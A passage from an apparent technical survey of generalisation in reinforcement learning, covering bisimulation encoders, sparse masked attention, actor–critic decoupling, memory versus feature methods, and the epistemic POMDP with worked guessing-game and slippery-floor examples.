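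Some of the low scores are no better than chance. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured how an agent scores in eight of the games when it acts at random. It scored 0.84 in BigFish, slightly more than IBAC-SNI's 0.8, and 3.15 in Heist, more than PPO's 2.7. These comparisons are approximate because the evaluations used different code and levels. Scores can also depend heavily on how a trained agent chooses its actions. In unseen levels of Miner, Keshari's trained agents averaged 5.93 when they sampled actions from their policy, but 0.60 when they always took the most likely action, which is less than the 1.17 scored by random play.

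### Grouping states that behave alike

An information bottleneck penalises every detail that the features retain, and the policy's training signal determines which details are worth keeping. Bisimulation instead defines which differences between states matter. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same immediate reward and the same probabilities of moving to each group of bisimilar states. A road under a blue sky and the same road under clouds are bisimilar if the traffic is the same, however much the pixels differ.

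Exact equality is too strict for continuous problems, where tiny differences would put almost every state in a group of its own. A bisimulation metric therefore measures how differently two states behave:

$$d(s_i, s_j) = \max_a \Big[(1-c)\,\big|R(s_i,a) - R(s_j,a)\big| + c\,W\big(P(\cdot \mid s_i,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s_j,a);\, d\big)\Big].$$

The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight future differences get. The Wasserstein distance $W$ is the smallest average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The definition is recursive, so a difference between states counts if it changes the reward now or leads to states that differ later.

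Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, train an encoder $\phi$ so that distances between codes match such a metric. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), draws pairs of stored observations and minimises

$$J(\phi) = \Big(\|z_i - z_j\|_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat{P}(\cdot \mid \bar{z}_i, a_i),\, \hat{P}(\cdot \mid \bar{z}_j, a_j)\big)\Big)^2,$$

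where $z = \phi(s)$ and $\hat{P}$ is a learned model that predicts the next code. The subscript in $W_2$ denotes a version of the Wasserstein distance with a simple formula for Gaussians. The bars mean that the encoder does not adjust its codes through these predictions.

If two camera frames show the same traffic in different weather, their rewards are equal and their predicted next codes should be close, so the loss pulls their current codes together. Suppose instead that one frame shows an empty road and the other shows a car about to hit a barrier, both with a current reward of 1. If their predicted next codes are 5 apart and equally uncertain, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ the loss pushes the current codes towards a distance of 4.95. The encoder thus learns to represent the barrier before any collision has lowered the reward.

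The loss relies on reward, so early in training, before the agent has found any, an encoder that gives every observation the same code has a loss of zero. The codes are also useful only for related tasks. Zhang and colleagues reused an encoder from a simulated walking task to learn standing and running, but they expect it would fail for picking up objects, because representing objects does not help with walking.

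The experiments tested DBC on simulated bodies in front of plain backgrounds, moving circles and natural videos. With plain backgrounds, a method that also learns to reconstruct the image generally did best. With natural videos, DBC did substantially better than the other methods, because a network that must reconstruct the whole image uses much of its capacity on the video. Agents trained with moving circles also coped with natural videos they had never seen, which is direct evidence that the features carried over.

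In a simulated highway task with realistic images, an agent using DBC drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for an agent that learned directly from the images and 107 for one using DeepMDP, an earlier method that also learns compact codes. However, the DBC agent's crashes were more severe than the DeepMDP agent's.

Zhang and colleagues also bound the error from treating similar states as one. If the metric puts all the states in a group within $\epsilon$ of each other, and the encoder's distances differ from the metric's by at most $\mathcal{L}$, the error in the optimal value is at most

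$$\frac{2\epsilon + 2\mathcal{L}}{(1-\gamma)(1-c)}.$$

With $\gamma = c = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound equals $20{,}000\,(\epsilon + \mathcal{L})$. Returns cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if $\epsilon + \mathcal{L}$ is below 0.005. It explains why the method should work with a nearly perfect encoder, but it is too loose to predict how well a trained encoder will perform.

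DBC uses its model of the next code only to train the encoder. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) applies a similar loss to an agent that plans with its model. It adds a second encoder that maps the model's codes to a space where distance reflects behaviour, and the agent plans in that space.

### Sparse attention and the reliability of the filter

All of these methods use a trained network to decide what to discard. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes many of them unreliable, because a network that learned to remove the background from training images is not guaranteed to remove it from new ones. The problem is visible in Zhang and colleagues' bound, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the encoder's largest error over all states, including unseen ones, while training can reduce the error only on states the agent has visited.

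Horsch and colleagues' solution builds on relational architectures, which compare parts of a scene with one another, usually through attention. The network divides the picture into patches, describes each by its features and position, and updates each description with information from the others. A rule such as "avoid an enemy in front of you" can then apply wherever the agent and the enemy appear.

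Attention alone does not guarantee good features. In Song and colleagues' CoinRun comparison, a network that applied attention directly to raw pixels had the lowest test score of the 16 architectures, 2.5. Horsch and colleagues therefore begin with a convolutional network and apply attention to its output. They add a mask that decides, for each pair of patches $i$ and $j$ in each layer, whether one may use information from the other:

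$$M_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(m_{ij} + b)\big).$$

The network computes the score $m_{ij}$ from the two patches, and $\sigma$ converts the score plus a fixed bias $b$ into a probability. A random draw using this probability sets the connection to 1 (open) or 0 (closed).

An ordinary input mask depends on the whole image, so an unfamiliar object in one corner could change which pixels it keeps everywhere. In the first layer of the new method, the score for a connection between two patches depends only on those two patches. If an agent and an enemy look as they did in training, the connection between them gets the same score whatever the rest of the level contains. Later layers combine information from more patches, but only through connections that the earlier masks left open.

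To keep most connections closed, training counts the open paths from the input patches to the output, $|A^{\text{out}}|$, and divides by the largest possible number, $\mu$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\alpha - \frac{|A^{\text{out}}|}{\mu}\right)^2\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of paths that the designer wants to keep, usually 5%. The agents trained on 200 levels in each of ten Procgen games. The table gives average returns on 100 unseen levels over ten runs.

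| Game | Convolutional network | Attention | Attention with input mask | Sparse masked attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 2.35 | 11.32 | 11.96 | 21.61 |
| Chaser | 6.12 | 2.71 | 2.25 | 8.73 |
| Climber | 5.01 | 5.71 | 5.54 | 6.76 |
| CoinRun | 8.92 | 8.42 | 8.21 | 8.84 |
| Dodgeball | 2.19 | 3.85 | 4.86 | 10.95 |
| FruitBot | 27.68 | 30.07 | 29.61 | 30.74 |
| Heist | 1.98 | 2.62 | 2.74 | 4.12 |
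| Leaper | 3.71 | 8.88 | 8.39 | 9.11 |
| Maze | 4.69 | 4.88 | 4.49 | 5.41 |
| StarPilot | 42.56 | 36.69 | 38.43 | 46.38 |

Sparse masked attention scored highest in every game except CoinRun, where the convolutional network scored slightly higher. An input mask helped ordinary attention in only four of the ten games. The size of the benefit also fits the idea behind the method. In Dodgeball, where an agent can mostly react to its surroundings, every level of sparsity that Horsch and colleagues tried improved the test score. In Maze, where the right turn can depend on a distant wall, sparsity helped much less.

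The training scores complicate this explanation. The new method raised the training score on BigFish from 14.42 with ordinary attention to 26.51, and on Maze from 5.78 to 9.77. In eight of the ten games, the generalisation gap grew because training scores rose more than test scores. Sparse masks clearly improved these attention networks' play, but some of the improvement came from learning the training levels better, which a more reliable filter on unseen images would not explain.

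Horsch and colleagues also mapped which parts of the screen the agents used. In an unseen Dodgeball level, the agent with an input mask used irrelevant areas, while the sparse agent used the area it was facing. Such maps are weak evidence of good features, because Bertoin and Rachelson found that plain PPO agents could have tightly focused maps and still score lower than agents trained with CLOP.

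The broader claim about unreliable filters still rests mostly on argument, because the experiments compare the new method only with input masking, not with DrAC, an information bottleneck or bisimulation. CLOP's published scores are about the same as the new method's or higher in six of the ten games, although its agents played a different set of test levels. Zhang and colleagues' transfer from moving circles to natural videos also shows that an ordinary learned encoder can work on unfamiliar images. Sparse masked attention depends on such an encoder too, since a convolutional network encodes the patches before any mask is applied. If new artwork makes that network encode an enemy as a wall, the mask will receive the wrong features.

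## What happens when a method is used on the other problem

If hidden parameters and unfamiliar images are separate problems, a method for one should do little for the other and may even make it worse. The theoretical case for this is strong, but the experimental results are more mixed, because several methods have helped with both.

### Why the methods should not be interchangeable

Suppose an encoder turns the current observation $o$ into features $f(o)$. Any policy that acts on the features is also a policy that acts on $o$, so

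$$\max_{\pi} J\big(\pi(a \mid f(o))\big) \;\le\; \max_{\pi} J\big(\pi(a \mid o)\big).$$

Better features can raise the left side only as far as the right side. On the floor with unknown grip, the right side is 2 points over ten steps for a robot without a camera, however well it processes its joint readings. Adding memory raises the right side to 5.4 points without any change to the features.

Some feature methods can also remove useful evidence. Suppose wet concrete is slippery and looks darker than dry concrete. With a camera, the robot can earn the full 6 points, as it did with matte and shiny floors. To prepare the robot for new lighting, its designer randomly brightens and darkens the training images and penalises it for acting differently on the altered copies. A brightened picture of a wet floor can look just like a picture of a dry one, so a strong penalty forces the robot to treat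 both floors alike. Without memory, its best option is to go slow everywhere, which earns 2 points.

This designer has broken Raileanu and colleagues' rule that an edit must leave the correct action unchanged. But to follow the rule, a designer has to know which parts of the picture reveal the physics. Bisimulation is less prone to this mistake because it uses rewards and transitions to determine what to discard. Going fast earns different rewards on the two floors, so a robot that has tried both should learn to encode them differently.

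If a network misreads an image and encodes an unfamiliar enemy as a wall, its memory will store that mistake. Memory can also make it easier for an agent to memorise levels. Many levels may share an opening screen, but the first ten screens together may identify a single training level, so a recurrent agent can repeat the route that worked there.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) report some evidence of this in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced CoinRun. A CoinRun agent needs to know its own velocity, which a single image does not show. The researchers tried painting the velocity into a corner of the image, supplying several frames and using a recurrent network. Agents learned adequately with all three methods, but those using several frames or a recurrent network generalised less well.

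In another experiment, recurrent agents were trained on random mazes and saw only the 9-by-9 patch of cells around their position. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those mazes and 68% of new ones. With 16,000 training mazes, they solved 99% and 87%, and the gap closed only at about 128,000. On CoinRun, a memoryless agent with the same convolutional network trained on 8,000 levels, and its score on new levels was within one percentage point of its training score. The maze results show that a recurrent agent can overfit even when the task requires memory. The comparison with CoinRun does not isolate the effect of memory, because mazes differ from CoinRun in other ways and an agent needs memory to explore them efficiently.

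### Small networks for control, deep networks for images

Igl and colleagues cite two studies for each half of their contrast between small networks for control and deep ones for images.

In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained linear policies, which compute each motor command as a weighted sum of the sensor readings, and slightly richer policies that first pass the readings through random sine functions. The linear policies scored 3,651 on Hopper and 6,440 on Humanoid, compared with 3,668 and 6,482 for neural networks. These are scores on the training tasks, so they show that a simple policy can be enough, but not that it generalises better.

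To test robustness, they pushed a walking body for half a second, or turned a swimming one to face another way, and measured how far it travelled. These tests did not involve hidden physics either, because a push changes positions and velocities, which the policy observes. Starting training episodes from varied positions, including lying on the ground, was important for recovery. Extra capacity helped on a walking task with such varied starts, where the policy with 500 sine functions scored highest, the neural network came second, and the linear policy learned a less efficient gait.

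Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) provide more direct evidence in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*. On five simulated tasks, they compared networks with two layers of 64 units and networks with two layers of 16. They then tested the policies under noise or changes to physical parameters such as mass, friction and gravity. The smaller networks often did better, but no remedy worked consistently across tasks and types of change. Training return and test performance were negatively correlated in 18 of 20 combinations of task and disturbance, although each correlation was based on only seven variants of PPO. The networks had no memory, so the small ones could not have succeeded by inferring the friction. They may have fitted the training physics less closely.

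For images, Igl and colleagues cite a study of pattern classification, which involves no agent, and the CoinRun study. The CoinRun study compared a three-layer convolutional network with a deeper one that also had residual connections. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

| Training levels | Shallow, training | Shallow, test | Deep, training | Deep, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
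| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 500 levels, both networks almost mastered the training set, so the deep network's lead of nearly 10 points on new levels reflects better generalisation. With 4,000 levels, the shallow network also fell behind in training, which accounts for some of the difference. A deeper and wider network did better still, but gains diminished beyond that size.

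Later work on images mostly supports this finding. Song and colleagues found that extra parameters also helped fully connected networks given shrunken CoinRun images, and Cobbe and colleagues found that larger convolutional networks did better on Procgen. *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale* (2024) also attributes better generalisation to scale, along with changes to the architecture. The finding for images is therefore much better supported than the one for control.

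The number of training environments may also partly explain the contrast. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison of network sizes, the standard training simulator had one fixed set of physical parameters, so extra capacity could only help the policy fit those parameters more closely. On CoinRun, deeper networks had no advantage when trained on 100 levels but a large one when trained on 4,000. Large control policies might also generalise better than small ones if both were trained on thousands of different bodies.

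### Why the critic needs information that the actor should ignore

An agent can face both kinds of problem within a single network. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) gives an example from the Procgen game Ninja. Two levels open with scenes that are equivalent except for the background, which is black in one and blue in the other. The correct action in both is to move right. But a trained agent needs 24 steps to finish the black level and 50 to finish the blue one, and the only reward is 10 points at the end.

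With a discount factor of 0.99, the opening scene has a value of $10 \times 0.99^{24} \approx 7.86$ in the black level and $10 \times 0.99^{50} \approx 6.05$ in the blue one. The scene does not show how long the level is. The length is therefore a hidden context for the critic, which must predict the return, but it is irrelevant to the actor.

In a new level, the critic can at best average over the likely lengths. On 200 training levels, however, it can learn to associate black backgrounds with a high return and blue ones with a lower return. If the actor and critic share features, the actor's features then also encode the background, and an unfamiliar background can disrupt the actor's choice of action.

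Raileanu and Fergus cite earlier Procgen results in which separate networks for the actor and the value function trained far worse than a shared one. The actor's training signal is sparse and noisy, and its network benefits from the denser signal of value prediction. Their method, DAAC, therefore uses a separate network to predict the value, but also trains the actor's network to predict the advantage of each action.

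In the Ninja example, wasting one step loses about 0.079 points in the short level and 0.061 in the long one. These amounts differ by only 0.018, whereas the values of the two opening scenes differ by 1.81. Identifying the level therefore helps the actor's network much less in learning the advantage than it would in learning the value.

A second version, IDAAC, also trains a discriminator to predict which of two observations came first in an episode, and trains the actor's features to make this prediction impossible. This discourages the features from encoding how much of the level remains. The table gives average Procgen scores, scaled so that plain PPO scores 100. PPG is an earlier method that also separates much of the actor's training from the critic's.

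| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| UCB-DrAC | 118.9 | 139.7 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

DAAC accounts for almost all of the improvement. The discriminator adds only 1.4 points, well within the variation between runs. PPG did better on the training levels but worse on new ones, as would be expected if some of what it learned was specific to the training levels. Raileanu and Fergus also tested two alternatives on four games. One used separate networks but still had the actor's network predict values, and the other used a single network to predict both values and advantages. Both did worse than DAAC.

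They also found that PPO agents trained on more levels had larger errors in their value estimates and higher test scores. This is weaker evidence, because adding levels would improve generalisation and make values harder to predict even if shared features did no harm. They acknowledge having no firm theoretical explanation for why predicting advantages helps.

The critic also needs extra information when the physics is hidden. For Peng and colleagues' robot arm, only the critic received the true parameters. In both cases, the critic can use information that the actor should not depend on, so separating their inputs or features may help with either problem.

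IDAAC's discriminator could do harm if the agent had to test its environment. On the floor with unknown grip, a robot with $n$ steps left earns $0.6n - 0.6$ on average if it goes fast to test the floor, and $0.2n$ if it goes slow. Testing is therefore better with two or more steps left, but not on the last step, when the robot can't use the result. A robot whose features contain no information about the remaining time cannot make this choice correctly. Raileanu and Fergus accept that ignoring the remaining time will not suit every problem.

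### An information bottleneck under changed physics

Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied a feature method to changes in physics. Their agent has an information bottleneck like IBAC's. A large bottleneck penalty from the start can prevent the agent from learning, so they set the penalty's weight $\beta$ to zero at first and increase it gradually.

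| Task | What varied | Training range | Test range | Result compared with no bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Push force; pole length | 7–13; 0.45–0.55 | 1–40; 0.1–1.7 | Succeeded in almost all settings, while the ordinary agent failed at unseen pole lengths |
| HalfCheetah | Density of the torso | 750–1,000 | 50–2,000 | Better in most settings, especially at low density |
| Humanoid | Scale of mass and joint damping | 0.8–1.25 | 0.5–1.55 | About 30% higher average return on unseen values |

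In six more extreme CartPole settings, with forces of 80 or 160 and poles up to 6.8 long, the agent with the bottleneck scored above 195 out of 200 every time. Performance collapsed when the bottleneck was too strong, because the code no longer held enough information to control the body.

It is unclear whether the parameters in these experiments were hidden, so the results may not contradict the claim that better features cannot help with hidden parameters. Lu and colleagues write that the agent receives the context directly, yet their description of CartPole's input lists only the position and velocity of the cart, the angle of the pole and the velocity of its tip. The agent had no uncertainty to deal with if it received the context, and no memory with which to infer the context if it did not.

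CartPole is also a poor test of uncertainty, because the best policy is much the same for poles of different lengths. The ordinary agent's failure at unseen lengths therefore suggests that it overfitted to the training physics, not that it lacked information it needed.

HalfCheetah and Humanoid are harder to interpret, because their best actions may well depend on density or mass. A change in mass also leads a body into positions and speeds that it rarely reached in training, so the policy has to respond to unfamiliar inputs, even though these are joint readings and not images. A coarser code may help by representing these inputs like familiar ones. The bottleneck can thus reduce the part of the loss that comes from unfamiliar states, but not the part that comes from not knowing the mass.

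The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Lu and colleagues chose $\beta$ by evaluating policies at intervals as the penalty increased, and they do not describe a separate set of validation contexts. If they used the test contexts to choose $\beta$, the reported gains would be somewhat too high.

### Randomness in the environment and in the actions

Domain randomisation helps with both problems, but what the agent learns depends on what the designer randomises. Random wall colours teach it to ignore colour, while random friction teaches it to move in a way that works acceptably across different floors or, if it has memory, to test how slippery the floor is and adapt. The CoinRun study covered random parts of the training images with coloured rectangles and noted that this closely resembles domain randomisation in robotics. The rectangles improved scores on new levels, but they gave the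 agent no practice in acting under uncertainty about the physics.

Zhao and colleagues found that training with varied physics often made policies more robust to noise in their sensors and motors, but it did not clearly help their two-legged walker with new physics. Under moderate changes in physics, the walker's average score was 3,229 after ordinary training and 2,985 after training with varied physics. Under larger changes, the averages were 2,462 and 2,468. These policies had no memory, so they could only have learned a compromise between the different physics they were trained on.

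Making the agent act more randomly has also helped with both problems. On CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues found that a larger entropy bonus improved generalisation more than weight decay, dropout, image augmentation or batch normalisation. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones helped about as much. In Zhao and colleagues' continuous control experiments, adding an entropy bonus usually improved test performance under noise and changed physics. A likely reason in both cases is that random actions take the agent through a wider range of states during training, so it has to learn more than one successful path.

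### What a fair crossed experiment would need

Most of these studies change the task, the input and the training method together. A fairer experiment would use one task, such as making a robot walk using a camera, and test agents on it with new friction, new scenery, both and neither. In each condition, it would compare a plain agent, one with memory, one with a feature method and one with both memory and a feature method.

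Let $G_{\text{mem}}$ be the increase in test return from adding memory, and $G_{\text{feat}}$ the increase from adding the feature method. If the two problems really need different methods, then

$$G_{\text{mem}}(\text{friction}) > G_{\text{mem}}(\text{scenery}), \qquad G_{\text{feat}}(\text{scenery}) > G_{\text{feat}}(\text{friction}).$$

In the strictest version of the claim, the smaller gain on each side would be zero.

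The experimenter would first have to confirm that friction changes the best action. They could do this by training a specialist on each floor and testing it on the others. If returns barely fall, the task has the same weakness as CartPole. Friction and scenery should also have the same number of training values, because the benefit of a deep network on CoinRun depended heavily on the number of levels.

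A recurrent network also adds parameters, which may help on images for reasons unrelated to memory. A suitable control is the same network with its memory erased after every step. All agents should get the same amount of tuning, on contexts outside the training and test sets.

Recent studies cover parts of this design. Jeen and colleagues (2025) tested memory, and *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) tested a history encoder, both under changes in physics but not in scenery. Horsch and colleagues (2026) tested changes in scenery but not in physics, comparing feature methods on new Procgen levels.

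One more condition would test whether invariance can hurt performance. In one version of the task, dark floors would always be slippery, while in another the colour would be random. Training the robot to ignore colour should help in the random version but lower its return in the version where dark floors are always slippery. The loss should be smaller for a robot that can test the floor with its feet.

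## How limited training turns a feature problem into an uncertainty problem

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that limited training makes misreading a screen more like being unable to sense friction. After a few hundred levels, many ways of reading the screen fit everything the agent has seen, but some of them would lead to different actions on the next level. The agent then has to act without knowing which reading is right, even though everything it needs is on the screen.

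### The zookeeper and the map

Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo after training in a limited number of others. It can follow a hand-drawn map, which unambiguously identifies the otter enclosure, or it can look through the windows of all the habitats, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo.

With practice, the robot learns to read every training map correctly. Following the map then works better than looking through the windows in every training zoo, so an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm teaches the robot to follow the map. In a new zoo, the robot has to read a map it has never seen. If it reads 80% of new maps correctly, it finds the otters 15 percentage points less often than it would have by looking through the windows, and its training scores don't show this.

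The map is visible and relevant, so this is a feature problem. It also satisfies Irpan and Song's principle of unchanged optimality, since reading the map correctly is the best policy in every zoo. But looking through the windows helps because it works whether or not the robot reads the map correctly, even though it doesn't improve the robot's map reading. Going slowly is similarly tolerable on both grippy and slippery floors.

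### The epistemic POMDP

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that comes from a lack of data, so more training could remove it. Ghosh and colleagues represent it with a posterior, which is a belief about the true environment $M$ given the training data $D$. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(M \mid D) \propto P(D \mid M)\,P(M),$$

where the prior $P(M)$ is the belief before training. Each $M$ is a complete contextual MDP, not a single level, so it specifies what would happen in every level, including those the agent has never played. In the zoo example, each plausible $M$ assigns an enclosure to every possible map. All of them agree on the training maps, but they differ on others.

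The epistemic POMDP turns this belief into a decision problem. Each episode starts with a random draw of $M$ from the posterior. The agent observes the states of $M$ as usual, but nothing tells it which $M$ it is in. A policy's expected return is therefore

$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big].$$

This equals the expected test return if the prior is right. Suppose the true environment $M^*$ really is a random draw from $P(M)$, and $M^*$ then generates the training data. Given those data, the probability that $M^*$ is any particular $M$ is $P(M \mid D)$, so

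$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_{M^*}(\pi) \mid D\big] = \sum_M P(M \mid D)\, J_M(\pi) = J_{\text{po}}(\pi).$$

A policy is therefore Bayes-optimal for generalisation exactly when it maximises return in the epistemic POMDP. The true environment stays the same between test episodes, whereas the epistemic POMDP draws a new one each time. This does not affect the average return, because in a zero-shot test the agent carries nothing from one episode to the next. The equivalence holds only on average over all the environments that could have produced the data, so the Bayes-optimal policy may not be the best one in a particular environment. For example, a zookeeper that happens to read a new map correctly would do worse if it looked through the windows instead.

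The block MDP shows where the hidden information comes from. A perfect decoder exists, but after limited training, many candidate decoders $f$ agree on all the training images but disagree on a new image $x$. The probability that $x$ shows state $s$ is then

$$b(s \mid x) = \sum_{f:\, f(x) = s} P(f \mid D).$$

The agent has a belief about its state, just as a robot has a belief about the floor it is on. The agent does not know which decoder is correct, so the choice of decoder acts as a hidden parameter.

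This uncertainty still differs from uncertainty about friction, because more training can rule out wrong decoders but does not help a robot tell which floor it is on. Rahme (2022) makes a similar distinction in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, a doctoral thesis that includes a version of the paper. Methods for hidden dynamics assume that the agent cannot observe the context, whereas in the epistemic POMDP the agent may observe the context perfectly and still not know how the environment behaves in it.

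*Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) notes that the epistemic POMDP is a Bayes-adaptive MDP whose initial belief comes from what the agent learned in training. Rahme adds that only a single evaluation episode counts. Many exploration algorithms give up early reward to learn an environment thoroughly, which increases total reward over a long period of training but may not within one episode.

### Guessing until the answer is right

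Ghosh and colleagues use a guessing game to show what kind of policy this problem requires. The agent sees a picture and guesses what it shows. It receives a penalty for each wrong guess and keeps guessing for the same picture until it is right, which ends the episode. Every picture has one correct label, so an agent with unlimited training pictures could learn to name each one on the first guess, without memory.

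Suppose that, given the training data, a new picture shows a T-shirt with probability 0.64 and a coat with probability 0.36, and that each wrong guess loses the agent 1 point. Under the Bayes-optimal policy, the agent guesses "T-shirt" first and, if that is wrong, eliminates it and guesses "coat". It therefore loses 0.36 points on average.

A memoryless agent cannot eliminate anything, because it sees the same picture after a wrong guess as before. If it guesses label $i$ with probability $\pi_i$ each time and $i$ is correct, it needs $1/\pi_i$ guesses on average, all but one of them wrong. Its expected number of wrong guesses is therefore

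$$\frac{0.64}{\pi_1} + \frac{0.36}{\pi_2} - 1, \qquad \pi_1 + \pi_2 = 1.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\pi_1/\pi_2 = \sqrt{0.64/0.36} = 4/3$. The best memoryless agent guesses "T-shirt" with probability 4/7 and "coat" with probability 3/7, and makes $1.12 + 0.84 - 1 = 0.96$ wrong guesses on average. In general, it samples labels in proportion to the square roots of their probabilities. It guesses "coat" more often than 36% of the time because a low $\pi_2$ leads to a long run of wrong guesses when the answer is a coat.

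An ordinary algorithm learns to repeat its top guess, which is always right on the training pictures. On the new picture, this guess is right 64% of the time, and otherwise the policy repeats a wrong answer until the episode ends. The policy loses $0.36 \times 20 = 7.2$ points on average if the episode stops after 20 guesses, and its expected loss is infinite if there is no limit.

This problem does not arise in ordinary image classification, where only one guess counts, so a classifier can pick its most likely label without needing a strategy for what to do next if that label is wrong. The best single guess is "T-shirt", which is wrong 36% of the time, while the mixture that suits repeated guessing would be wrong 48% of the time.

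*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* describes the same failure in a maze that the agent sees in full from above, so the best policy with full knowledge is deterministic and memoryless. But if an agent with such a policy misreads a new maze and walks into a wall, its observation doesn't change, so it repeats the action and can stay stuck until the episode ends. An adaptive agent would try another direction after failing to move, and a randomised one would eventually get away by chance. Keshari's result in Miner, where sampling actions worked far better than always taking the most likely one, fits this account.

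Adaptation can matter far more in longer searches than in the guessing game. *Beyond Markovian* (2025), a paper on reasoning in language models, proves that an adaptive policy's test-time return can exceed that of the best memoryless policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps needed to reach the answer.

### Why the amount of randomness has to vary

An entropy bonus makes a policy more random, which in some cases solves the problem for agents without memory. In a simplified guessing game, any guess ends the episode and guess $k$ earns $r_k$. With a standard entropy bonus, the best policy makes guess $k$ with probability proportional to $e^{r_k}$. Rahme shows, following earlier work by Eysenbach and Levine, that this is also the best memoryless policy for repeated guessing if label $k$ has probability proportional to $e^{2r_k}$. To meet this condition for the T-shirt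 and the coat, the two rewards would have to differ by about 0.29. The entropy bonus is then equivalent to one particular belief about the labels, which the training data may not justify.

The right amount of randomness also differs from one observation to another. If all the plausible labellers agree that a picture shows a T-shirt, the agent should always guess "T-shirt". Guessing it only four times in seven would add 0.75 wrong guesses on average, with no benefit.

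Such unnecessary randomness hurts performance more over a sequence of actions. Rahme proves this with an agent that descends a binary tree, choosing left or right at each of $n$ levels. The goal is at either the far left or the far right of the bottom row, with equal probability. If the agent reaches any other place in that row, it returns to the top. The best memoryless policy chooses left or right with equal probability at the top and then keeps going in that direction, so it reaches the goal on half its descents and needs two descents on average.

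Now suppose the agent also turns the wrong way 10% of the time at each later level. With ten levels, it succeeds on $\frac{1}{2} \times 0.9^9$, or 19%, of its descents, so it needs about five on average. With 50 levels, it needs about 350. A deterministic agent always reaches the same place, so it never finds the goal in at least one of the two cases. The agent has to be random at the top of the tree, where it is uncertain, and consistent at the levels below.

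The best policy may take actions that are suboptimal in every plausible environment. In another of Rahme's constructions, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or switch in one of two ways. In one environment, the first switch earns 1 and the second $-2$, while in the other the rewards are reversed. If the environments are equally likely, each switch earns $-0.5$ on average, so the best memoryless policy is to stay, even though one of the switches would earn more in each environment. The zookeeper's windows are a similar compromise. A designer cannot find such a policy just by working out the best policy for each plausible environment and choosing among the actions those policies take.

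### A floor whose texture the robot may misread

The floor example shows how far an agent can make up for a feature failure by handling uncertainty well. As before, grippy floors are matte, slippery floors are shiny, and both are equally likely. Over ten steps, going fast earns 10 on a grippy floor and $-10$ on a slippery one, while going slow earns 2 on either. The robot reads the texture of every training floor correctly, but it reads a new floor correctly only with probability $q$, and its reading stays the same throughout the episode.

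If the robot commits to its reading, it earns 10 on a grippy floor that it reads correctly and 2 on one that it misreads. On a slippery floor, it earns 2 or $-10$. Its average return is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[10q + 2(1-q)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[2q - 10(1-q)\big] = 10q - 4.$$

Committing earns 6 points on the training floors, where $q = 1$. A robot that ignores the texture and tests the floor by going fast on the first step earns 5.4, so training favours committing. But on new floors, committing earns less than 5.4 whenever $q$ is below 0.94.

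The Bayes-optimal robot uses both sources of evidence. With $q = 0.9$, a floor that looks matte is grippy with probability 0.9, so going fast once and then adapting earns $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 9.08$ on average. If the floor looks shiny, the same strategy would earn only $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 1.72$, so the robot goes slow from the start and earns 2. The two readings are equally common, so the average return is 5.54.

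| Probability of reading a new floor correctly | Commit to the reading | Ignore the texture and test | Combine both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 6.00 | 5.40 | 6.00 |
| 0.95 | 5.50 | 5.40 | 5.77 |
| 0.90 | 5.00 | 5.40 | 5.54 |
| 0.80 | 4.00 | 5.40 | 5.40 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 5.40 | 5.40 |

Below $q \approx 0.87$, testing is worthwhile even on a floor that looks shiny. The texture then no longer affects what the robot does, so the best policy is the same as for a robot with no camera.

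At $q = 0.9$, the robot that commits has a generalisation gap of 1 point. Handling the uncertainty well recovers 0.54 of this without any change to the robot's vision. Only better features, or enough additional training floors to produce them, can recover the other 0.46. The feature problem has become partly an uncertainty problem, and the proportions depend on how much the agent loses by checking its reading. If one fast step on a slippery floor broke the robot's leg, checking would be worth much less and accurate vision much more.

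Randomising would not help a memoryless robot here, because one of the two speeds is always best for a given reading. But in the guessing game, a single correct guess ends the episode, so it helps to give every plausible answer some chance.

### LEEP

Ghosh and colleagues turned the theory into LEEP (linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP), an algorithm for image-based games. Calculating a posterior over complete games is not feasible, so LEEP represents it with a small group of policies, each trained on a different sample of the levels.

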